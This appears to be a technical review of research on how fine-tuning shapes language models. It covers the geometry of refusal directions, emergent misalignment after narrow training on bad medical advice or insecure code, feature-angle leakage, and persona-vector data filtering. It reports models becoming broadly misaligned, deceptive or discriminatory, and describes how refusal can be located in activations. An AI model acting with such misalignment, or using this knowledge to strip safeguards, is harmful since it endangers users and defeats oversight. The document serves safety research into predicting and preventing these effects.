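Suppose all refusals begin with "I", and the token vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. If the model puts all its probability on "Sure" for every harmful prompt, all the gradient steps are parallel. If it puts all its probability on "Sure" for one prompt and "Here" for another, the two steps are 60 degrees apart. If it divides its probability equally among ten tokens for each prompt, with no token in common, the angle is only 25 degrees. So a repeated opening gives nearly parallel steps unless the model confidently predicts different openings for different prompts. Contexts with the same next word move closer together, as in the theory of Zhao and colleagues, but here the effect appears after a single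 step.

Real refusals tend to begin with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most frequent refusals from the newer Llama-3.1-8B also begin with "I". The 2024 paper also found that safety training changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens, which partly justifies analysing only the first token.

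### Counting the openings

Parallel gradients point in one direction. To find out how many directions a more varied dataset would give, Labunets records the first token of each refusal in a matrix E, which has a row for each refusal and a column for each token. An entry is 1 if the refusal begins with that token and 0 otherwise.

To find the stable rank of E, consider EᵀE. Its entry for tokens k and l counts the refusals that begin with both k and l. No refusal begins with two different tokens, so all the entries off the diagonal are zero. The entries on the diagonal are the counts cₖ of each first token, and these are the squared singular values of E. The stable rank is their sum, which is the number of refusals N, divided by the largest of them:

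stable rank of E = N / (largest cₖ) = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token).

If all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If four openings appear 20 times each, the stable rank is 4. But if 74 refusals begin with "I" and three other openings appear twice each, the stable rank is only 1.08. Adding a few unusual refusals to a repetitive dataset therefore barely changes the stable rank.

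The gradients also depend on what the model expects. If P is the matrix of predicted probabilities and W has the token vectors as its columns, the gradients are the rows of

(P − E)Wᵀ.

Suppose four openings are equally common, the token vectors are again orthogonal, and the model is certain to say "Sure". Every step then includes a move away from "Sure", and this shared part reduces the stable rank from 4 to 1.6. With 16 equally common openings, it is only 1.9. If the model's predictions are spread thinly over many tokens, the shared part almost disappears and four openings give a stable rank close to 4. A developer can calculate all of this before training, from the dataset and the starting model.

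### From gradients to activations

Training changes the weights, not the activations directly. If J contains the derivatives of h with respect to the weights, a small step with learning rate η changes h by about

−ηJJᵀg.

The matrix JJᵀ can rotate the gradient. For example, if it multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second alone, it turns (1, 1) into (4, 1), which is 31 degrees away. In a transformer, JJᵀ varies from prompt to prompt, so parallel gradients can produce changes that aren't parallel. If JJᵀ were the same for every prompt, the changes would still be parallel.

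To get the gradient at a middle layer, we multiply the last-layer gradient by the derivatives of all the layers in between. Labunets proves that if this product were the same for every prompt, it could change the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Labunets fitted an approximate shared map from layer 15 to layer 7 using 80 examples, and its κ was 15.4. The bound then allows the stable rank to change by a factor of up to 238, which rules nothing out, because the stable rank of 80 gradients always lies between 1 and 80. So although the theory is precise about last-layer gradients, the geometry of the middle layers has to be measured.

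### Tests on a small model

Labunets tested the theory on OLMo-2 1B, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training. On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and the difference between its average activations had almost no effect on refusal. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed nearly the same through preference training and reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the written refusals determined the direction, but the stages also differ in data and number of steps, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

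The main test used the finished chat model. For each prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step on the first token of a response, recorded how the activation changed, and then restored the weights. This produced a matrix of activation changes for each of seven sets of prompts. Labunets compared each one with a matrix of refusal activations, in which each row is the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average harmless activation. The average of these rows is the refusal direction.

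For 60 prompts, both matrices had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, and the two values were close in every dataset. This agreement is better evidence than the low values themselves, because any set of vectors with a large shared component has a low stable rank.

The leading axis of the activation changes only partly matched the refusal direction. At layer 7, their mean absolute cosine was 0.56, which corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so the match was far better than chance. But only about a third of the axis's squared length lay along the refusal direction.

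Labunets also subtracted the averages from both matrices and compared the remaining variation. In every dataset, steps towards refusals in the last layer matched the variation among refusal activations better than steps towards other answers did. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal. The average direction, though, matched better at layer 7 than in the last layer.

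A control experiment points to a problem with using a finished model. Steps towards refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved it the opposite way. The formula explains the result for random words. The trained model already assigns a high probability to "I" as the first word of a refusal, so a step towards almost any other word is also a step away from "I". This would happen however the model had learned to refuse. The steps towards "I" are also affected. If the model already gives "I" a probability of 99%, the gradient is tiny, and its direction depends on the few other words that are still likely, which may be very different from the words that were likely under the base model.

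So the cosine of 0.56 is not a prediction made before refusal training. To make and test one, we could use the released checkpoints to calculate the activation changes in the base model and compare them with the refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning.

### Changing the openings

The experiments on the number of openings are closer to real predictions. Labunets first kept the model fixed and paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the layer-7 gradients was between 0.50 and 1.94 times the stable rank of E, so in this experiment counting first tokens predicted the gradients' stable rank to within a factor of two. In the last layer, the stable rank soon levelled off as the number of openings grew, because the model's own predictions stayed the same, as in the example with "Sure".

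Labunets then fine-tuned separate copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's dataset used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals, balanced as evenly as possible. The formula gives stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3 for E. The last two are lower than the number of openings because 40 refusals can't be divided equally among 12 or 16 openings. For each copy, Labunets used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the time.

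The stable rank of the refusal activations rose with the number of openings, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Models trained on more varied openings were also somewhat more robust to tampering with their activations. The theory correctly predicted from the data alone that the stable rank would rise, but not by how much. However, the starting model could already refuse harmful requests, and the study covers only one small model, trained on English text.

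Kim and Kim (2026) provide independent evidence in *Refuse without Refusal* that the opening matters, although they measured behaviour instead of geometry. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one comparison, they moved the standard refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end and kept the explanation as similar as possible. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 60% of a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 39%. It still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test, and its compliance rose from 2% to 4% in another. The way a refusal begins therefore affects which prompts the model refuses.

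### What the starting model contributes

Even a perfect calculation of how training moves the activations for harmful prompts would not be enough to predict the refusal direction. That direction is a difference between two averages, so

direction after training = difference before training + average change on harmful prompts − average change on harmless prompts.

Suppose the base model separates harmful from harmless prompts by (1, 0). Refusal training then moves the harmful activations by (0, 2) and, through spillover, the harmless ones by (0, 1). The final refusal direction is (1, 1), 45 degrees from the direction in which training moved the activations.

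The difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts before refusal training can be important. In four pairs of base and chat models, Arditi and colleagues compared the base model's activations with the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, even though base models don't normally refuse. They suggest that safety training uses an existing direction. The base version of OLMo-2 1B doesn't contradict this, because a model can represent harmfulness without using it to refuse. But the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts was not similar to the later refusal directions, so the starting model may contribute more to the refusal direction in some cases than in others.

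Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreak prompts and measured the change by fitting a linear map from its old activations to its new ones. With supervised training, a single component explained most of the change in the first ten layers and again in the last layer, but more were needed around layer 20. Refusals with a repeated opening would produce a single component in the last layer. With preference training by DPO, the number needed was still rising at the last layer. Labunets's derivation doesn't cover DPO, because DPO uses a different loss.

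The components found by Pan and colleagues had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, but this doesn't rule out deriving that direction from training. Their components are the directions in the old activations that the change depends on, and these can differ from the directions in which the activations move. The components also leave out any shift that is the same for every prompt.

### Refusals with different reasons

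If a shared opening produces a shared direction, models should represent refusals similarly even when they refuse for different reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 groups of four matched prompts. In each group, one prompt asks for information the model can't have, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for information it shouldn't reveal, such as a real person's phone number. The other two are similar prompts that the model should answer.

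They computed a direction for each kind of refusal in three chat models and in versions with further refusal training. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, which is an angle of 37 to 46 degrees. In the last layer of one model, the part the directions shared made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. This fits the idea that similar wording produces a similar direction.

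A shared opening explains other results less well. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, although a shared first token should have its most direct effect in the last layer. The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated sharply only in the final layers. A shared opening also doesn't explain why a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, while one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

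The high cosine could also come from a general concept of declining to answer, which the two kinds of refusal would share even if their wording differed. To distinguish the two explanations, one could train a model to begin safety refusals with one word and refusals from ignorance with another. If the first word determines much of the geometry, the cosine between the two directions should fall.

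## Does gradient descent favour broad misalignment because it needs smaller weights?

Refusal data specify at least how a refusal begins. A dataset of bad medical advice constrains the model less, because the model can fit it by giving harmful answers either in general or only about medicine. If the general behaviour requires a smaller change to the weights, the nearest-solution argument implies that gradient descent should favour it and make the model broadly misaligned.

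Suppose a linear model has two weights that affect the score of a bad answer. The first acts on every question, and increasing it by one unit raises the score by 3. The second acts only on medical questions, and increasing it by one unit raises the score by 1. Raising the score on medical questions by 1 would take an increase of 0.33 in the first weight alone or 1 in the second alone. Gradient descent changes both weights in proportion to their effects, so it increases the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. This also raises the score of bad answers to non-medical questions by 0.9. If the effects were 1 and 3 instead, that score would rise by only 0.1.

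So the argument works only if the pretrained network responds more strongly to a general push towards harmful answers than to a push towards harmful medical answers specifically.

### Training a narrowly bad model

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the two kinds of solution in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 bad answers to medical questions. Afterwards, about 40% of the model's replies to general questions were misaligned, and about 60% of its replies to medical questions gave bad advice.

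The researchers found it difficult to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned. They first mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they diluted the bad advice 1:12, the model stopped giving misaligned replies to general questions, but it also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

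A penalty on the KL divergence worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the medical examples as close parallels on other subjects, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. During training, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on these examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

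With a weaker penalty, some models also scored 0% on the general questions, but became misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned weights. These models had learned the broad solution in a suppressed form. The narrow models they analysed further did not become misaligned when scaled up.

They trained three pairs of broad and narrow solutions, all at layer 24 of 48. One pair consisted of single vectors added to the activations, one of rank-1 LoRA adapters and one of rank-32 LoRA adapters. They then ran three tests:

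- **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The broad solutions reached a low loss at smaller norms. Even when each solution had its own best norm, the broad one had the lower loss.
- **Stability.** They replaced the learned weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise orthogonal to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of x. For any given amount of noise, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions.
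- **Return.** They removed the KL penalty from the narrow models and continued training. Both the vectors and the LoRA adapters went back to the broad solution.

The stability result suggests another reason gradient descent might favour the broad solution, since random batches can make training drift towards flatter solutions whatever their norm.

However, the researchers also found that training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one, could produce a narrow solution without any penalty, although these models gave much less bad medical advice. The norm argument can account for this. Suppose each example has a private feature with an effect of 3, and all examples share a general feature with an effect of 1. With n examples, the smallest weight change that reaches the required score gets n/(n + 9) of that score from the general feature.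 This is 31% for 4 examples and over 99% for 6,000, because every example adds to the weight on the general feature, while only one adds to the weight on each private feature.

### Is it a choice between equal fits?

In these experiments, the broad solution fits the data better than the narrow one, so minimising the loss would favour it even if gradient descent had no bias towards small weights.

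The return to the broad solution also suggests that the two solutions differ in loss. In the linear example with squared error, the narrow change (0, 1) fits the data exactly, so the gradient is zero and the weights would not move after the penalty was removed. The language model's weights did move, so its narrow solution was not a minimum of the training loss.

With cross-entropy, a preference for small norms could also cause a return eventually, but only slowly. Suppose the linear example starts from narrow weights that give a score of 5. By the time the score reaches 10, the general weight supplies 45% of it. But getting from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as getting from zero to 5, and the loss falls about 150-fold along the way. A quick return would therefore suggest a real advantage in loss.

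*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar relapse in a method that penalises selected SAE features during fine-tuning. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further training, even though the penalty remained in place.

However, the comparison of losses is not entirely fair to the narrow solution. It was also trained to minimise a penalty, and adding a second objective usually makes a model do worse on the first. The penalty alone may explain some of the gap in loss.

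The optimizer complicates the question further, because experiments on emergent misalignment commonly use variants of Adam, and the implicit-bias theorems for Adam concern the size of the largest weight rather than the ordinary norm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for example, used AdamW for only about 256 steps, and weight decay shrinks the weights by less than 0.03% in that time.

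A small weight change also doesn't mean a small change in behaviour. The broad solution had about twice the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model, on both medical and general questions. If reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small KL divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, it should favour the narrow solution when both earn the same reward. Yet Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment too.

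### The cost of a conditional rule

Soligo's team has suggested, but not tested, that the broad solution may have a lower loss because a narrow rule depends on identifying which questions are medical. A question about jaw pain, for instance, could be medical or dental. Cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes, so a few unrecognised medical questions can outweigh good performance on the rest.

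Suppose a broad model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every medical question, so its average loss is 0.11. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 95% of the questions, but only 0.05 on the remaining 5%, which it misclassifies as non-medical. The narrow model does better on almost every question, yet its average loss is 0.20. If this explanation is right, the narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated on the questions that look least medical.

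Models do learn conditional rules when the data contain contrasting examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 25% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings.

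Code is easier to tell apart from conversation than medical advice is from other advice, which might explain why good advice on other subjects protected Soligo's model so poorly. But GPT-4o also learned a subtler distinction. Dubiński and colleagues trained it on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish, which made up 20% of the data. When told the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, but it gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. The two studies used different models, so we can't tell from them how much a clear boundary helps.

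The results also mean that a narrow medical model that scores 0% on general questions could still behave badly in other ways when a question merely mentions a hospital.

### From explanation to prediction

The norms, losses and noise tests all come from trained solutions, and the experts surveyed beforehand did not foresee emergent misalignment. So far, the norm argument is therefore only an after-the-fact explanation. In slides for a 2025 talk, Soligo acknowledged that the measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that the team had not validated them for prediction.

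To make a prediction, a developer would need to know the broad direction in advance, which may be possible if different datasets lead to the same one. To find this direction, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. Directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities above 0.8. Adding the direction to the original model caused misalignment, and removing one model's direction from another's activations made the second model aligned again. Before training on a new dataset, a developer could then test how much a small step along a known direction lowers the loss on that dataset.

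Li and colleagues found that the directions agree only for some kinds of data. They extracted directions from Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B after training on datasets in different formats:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
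| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The low cosines could partly reflect differences in writing style, since the directions come from the models' own responses. But the directions also affected behaviour differently. After training on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A developer can't assume that removing a direction found with one dataset will reduce misalignment in a model trained on another.

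It's also unclear why pretraining would create a broad direction that is so easy to use. Soligo and colleagues found that at a given norm, the broad solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. They suspect that pretraining makes general misalignment an important concept, but they did no pretraining experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text about AI, including one with extra examples of aligned AI. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets. Changing the pretraining text about AI was therefore not enough to remove the broad solution, but that solution could also come from the many human villains in ordinary text.

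### Can another learning schedule find the narrow solution?

If training only happens to reach a broad solution, a different path might lead to a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML workshop paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using 29 schedules for changing the learning rate during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, while others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

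Some runs had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run. On 24 standard questions, the largest gap in alignment score between two such runs was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On larger sets of 200 and 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the original gap came from using too few questions. On the larger sets, runs with lower training loss tended to be more misaligned, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.84.

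This is consistent with the broad solution having the lower loss. But a higher learning rate also trains the model further in the same number of steps, which could lower the loss and increase misalignment whatever the cause of the misalignment. Runs with the same learning rate had similar loss curves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may all have reached the same minimum. The study covers one model and one dataset, and none of the schedules constrained the model's answers on other subjects, as the KL penalty did.

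Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by lowering the learning rate. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Both findings can be true, because a model may write insecure code reliably long before its training loss stops falling.

The type of data also matters. Among the open models fine-tuned on insecure code, those that became misaligned had first learned most of the task. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, after learning only 39% of the task on average. Stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the performance. In the linear example, the general and medical weights grow together from the first step. This resembles the medical runs more than the coding runs, unless misalignment was already growing in the coding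 runs but too weak to affect the answers.

### How robust is the effect?

*An Emergent Mirage* reproduces emergent misalignment but questions how stable it is. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice for the same questions, then on bad advice again. The model recovered suddenly during the training on good advice, and the second round of bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. Both results depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths matched, the second round made the model misaligned again.

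The study also looked for an abrupt change in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. One occurred around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. Such a change is therefore not a reliable sign that training has switched to a broad solution. The study tested only one model, on eight questions, and doesn't conclude that emergent misalignment is absent.

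Li and colleagues accept that the effect is real but argue that it isn't surprising, because its strength depends on a prompt's distance from the training data. Before fine-tuning, that distance had almost no correlation with harmful answers (−0.07), so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern. One confounder remains, since closer prompts were also more open-ended in the three advice datasets, though not in insecure code. The scores are also quite noisy, as human and automatic ratings correlated at about 0.6.

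They also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with telling the original model to be evil. The instruction produced more harmful answers on average, but across four models their harmfulness had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. Fine-tuning, by contrast, has stronger effects on inputs that resemble the training data, as one would expect from the gradient calculations for lazy training, so it does not just switch on an evil persona everywhere.

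The rate of misaligned answers also fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues changed the format of the data but kept its content, rewriting advice as code or insecure code as advice. An explanation based only on the meaning of the data would not predict this drop.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 items to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and measured general ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

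The increase in bad behaviour varied widely between models, with no clear relationship to model size. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible increase), Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for part of its 0.565. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

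The usual eight questions also missed some changes. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced 0% misaligned answers to those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the same scale.

If the broad solution needed smaller weights in every model, Qwen3.8-27B should have become misaligned too. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture may have protected it. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and LoRA did not change the components that replace it in the other 48. If they are right, which solution needs the smallest weights depends on which weights the developer trains as well as on the data.

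## Do angles between features predict which training data do harm?

The norm argument concerns the weights, whereas Minegishi and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the activations. In their account, the features for insecure code point partly in the same direction as the features for toxic language, so training that strengthens the first also strengthens the second. A developer can measure these angles before fine-tuning and could in principle use them to predict which training data will do harm.

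### The leakage formula

Suppose the model reads each feature by taking the dot product of its activation h with the feature's direction. Let d₁ be the direction for insecure code and d₂ the direction for toxicity. If a higher reading of insecure code lowers the training loss, gradient descent pushes h along d₁, because d₁ is the derivative of d₁·h with respect to h. A step of size η moves the activation to h + ηd₁, and the toxicity reading changes by

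d₂·(h + ηd₁) − d₂·h = η d₁·d₂.

If both directions have length 1, the change is η times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.2, the toxicity feature rises a fifth as much as the insecure-code feature. The spillover theorem depends on a similar dot product, but between gradients instead of feature directions.

The formula assumes a fixed dictionary, in which neither direction turns during training, and it assumes that training moves the activation along d₁ alone. The second assumption is harder to defend. Training acts on the weights, so the activation doesn't have to move in the direction of its own gradient. For example, with the toy directions (1, 0) for insecure code and (0.6, 0.8) for toxicity, a push of (1, −0.75) raises the insecure-code reading and leaves the toxicity reading unchanged.

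Later layers may also filter out small readings, as the toy models of superposition do when they learn a negative bias. If a layer responds only to toxicity readings above 0.5, and the cosine between the insecure-code and toxicity features is 0.2, the insecure-code reading has to rise by 2.5 before the leak has any effect.

### Measuring the angles

Minegishi and colleagues used existing SAEs for five open models. To find features for insecure code, they gave each model a code sample and an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure. They kept the 100 SAE features whose activity on the final token correlated most strongly with the correct label. They found features for secure code and for correct and incorrect advice in the same way. For toxic features, they compared text with very high toxicity scores to text with very low ones. Finally, for each feature, they took the highest cosine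 with any toxic feature, and averaged these values.

For Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the secure-code features are no closer to the toxic ones than random directions would be. Features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were also closer to toxic features than those for correct advice. The gap between insecure and secure code appeared in all five models and in almost every layer.

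However, many moderately close pairs and a few identical ones can give the same average of highest cosines. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also on the toxic list, and so had a highest cosine of 1, and the other 83 each had a highest cosine of 0.047, the average would again be 0.209. Fine-tuning would then strengthen some toxic features directly, without any leakage.

The classification instruction could also affect the result. At the final token, the model is about to answer "insecure" or "incorrect", so some of the selected features may represent a negative verdict instead of the content of the data. But many of the insecure-code features promote words about file access and unsafe operations, which suggests that at least some of them are about code.

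### Do closer features mean more misalignment?

Within a model, the cosine separates the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that models with closer features are more prone to emergent misalignment, but their own numbers don't support this:

| Model | Cosine between insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 |
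| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 |

Llama has the highest cosine of the five models but gave far fewer misaligned answers than the other two models in the table. This could be partly because the SAEs differ in type and size, so the cosines may not be comparable across models.

After training on insecure code, Gemma-2 2B gave more misaligned answers than the 9B model (97 against 63), but after training on incorrect advice, the 9B model gave more in all three subjects. One cosine per model between bad and toxic features could not predict both results, because the models' order by cosine would have to reverse when the dataset changed.

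The authors describe their evidence as primarily correlational, since they never changed an angle to see whether misalignment followed. When they tracked Gemma-2 2B during fine-tuning, its activations became more similar to the insecure-code and toxic features while misaligned answers became more common. The formula predicts more specifically that the toxicity reading should rise about a fifth as much as the insecure-code reading, and a similar experiment could test this.

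No theorem about gradient descent predicts these angles, so they have to be measured. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features for insecure code and toxic language are close because the two occur together in pretraining text. But correlated features can also be orthogonal, depending on how many dimensions are available, and no formula yet predicts the measured 0.209 from the pretraining text.

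### When the push is known exactly

The formula assumes that the push lies along a single direction. Steering experiments meet this assumption because the researcher chooses one direction and adds it to the activations. If leakage depended mainly on angles, the cosine should then predict the side effects of steering well.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that such similarity-based rules performed poorly. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected, since some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. Its sign depended on the specific pair of steered and affected behaviours. Better forecasts had to model how the effect of steering propagates through the later layers. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found more support for predictions based on geometry. In GPT-2 small, the best single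 predictor of collateral effects was how crowded other features were around a feature's direction. This result was not statistically significant in a second small model, Pythia-70M.

The direction in which fine-tuning shifts a model's activations also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models did so 0.3% of the time. The cosine between the activation shift and a misaligned-persona direction fell from +0.17 for rank-1 LoRA to −0.10 for full fine-tuning. In a second, independent measurement of the shift, all the cosines for the chat model were negative, but full fine-tuning still had the lowest.

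Both methods started from the same model, with the same angles between its features, and used the same data. A forecast based only on the angles would therefore have been the same for both. The learning rates differed, so the choice of trainable weights may not be the only cause of the difference in their results.

Full fine-tuning caused broad misalignment when the data were bad medical advice, so it isn't safe in general. With that data, steering the activations away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Steering with random directions had no such effect.

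Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the opposite with LoRA on a 14B Qwen model. Removing a few persona directions from the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, although the model failed to learn the narrow behaviour as well. Persona directions can affect emergent misalignment, but the effect of blocking them depends on the setting.

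### Filtering data by geometry

A forecast could be useful even if it only ranked the examples within one dataset. Minegishi and colleagues tested this on a mixture of secure and insecure code. They compared the model's activation on each example with the toxic directions, removed the half of the data closest to them, and fine-tuned on the rest:

| Training data for Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
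|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Using geometry to choose which data to remove clearly worked better than removing data at random. On Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the count from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53. But the difference of two answers between geometry and the judge is far too small to show which is better, since resampling the answers would typically change each count by about seven.

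The test was also unfair to the judge, because its instructions were to look for dangerous or clearly illicit uses of code, under categories such as violence and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy. Much of the insecure code fits that exception. A judge instructed to look for security holes might have done better.

The perplexity figures are better evidence for the geometric filter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it should rise if a filter removes most of the insecure code. The judge raised perplexity more than the geometric filter, which raised it no more than random removal did. The geometric filter may therefore have picked out the insecure examples that cause the most misalignment, rather than all insecure code.

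### Projecting data onto a persona direction

This filter scores examples along a direction chosen in advance, not by the angle between two SAE features. Runjin Chen and colleagues made the same idea more systematic in 2025 with persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between the mean activations of two groups of responses, such as evil responses and ordinary ones. Building one requires only a description of the trait.

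To score a training example, we compare its answer y with the answer y′ that the model would give to the same prompt x:

score = v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector and a is the model's activation. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer gives (2, 0) and the model's own answer gives (0.5, 0), the score is 0.9. If the model's own answer also gave (2, 0), the score would be zero, because training on that answer would teach the model nothing new. All of this uses the model before fine-tuning, so the score passes the timing test.

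Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how this score relates to gradients. They start from influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight. For the activation along v on a test prompt, the simplest version of this estimate is

vᵀMg,

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The matrix M, built from derivatives with respect to the weights, describes how a change learned on the training example carries over to the test prompt. Replacing M with the identity, and g with the difference between the two activations, gives the persona score up to sign and scale.

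Setting M to the identity means assuming that every training example affects every test prompt in the same way. Li and colleagues found that misalignment depends on how close a prompt is to the training data, so this assumption should fail for prompts far from that data.

Kowal and colleagues observed such a failure. They mixed harmless examples with misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, ranked the examples by each method, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B on part of the data. Projections onto an "evil" vector worked better than ordinary influence functions for opinions and medical advice. The projections were much less reliable for the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers. Influence functions aimed at the vector worked best throughout, but took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the persona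 score and 57 for a version of that score that leaves out the model's own answer.

That simplest version did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the projection rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

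### High scores without harm

Results from Vetter and colleagues suggest that activations alone are an unreliable guide to which training data do harm. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same content did shift behaviour after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers.

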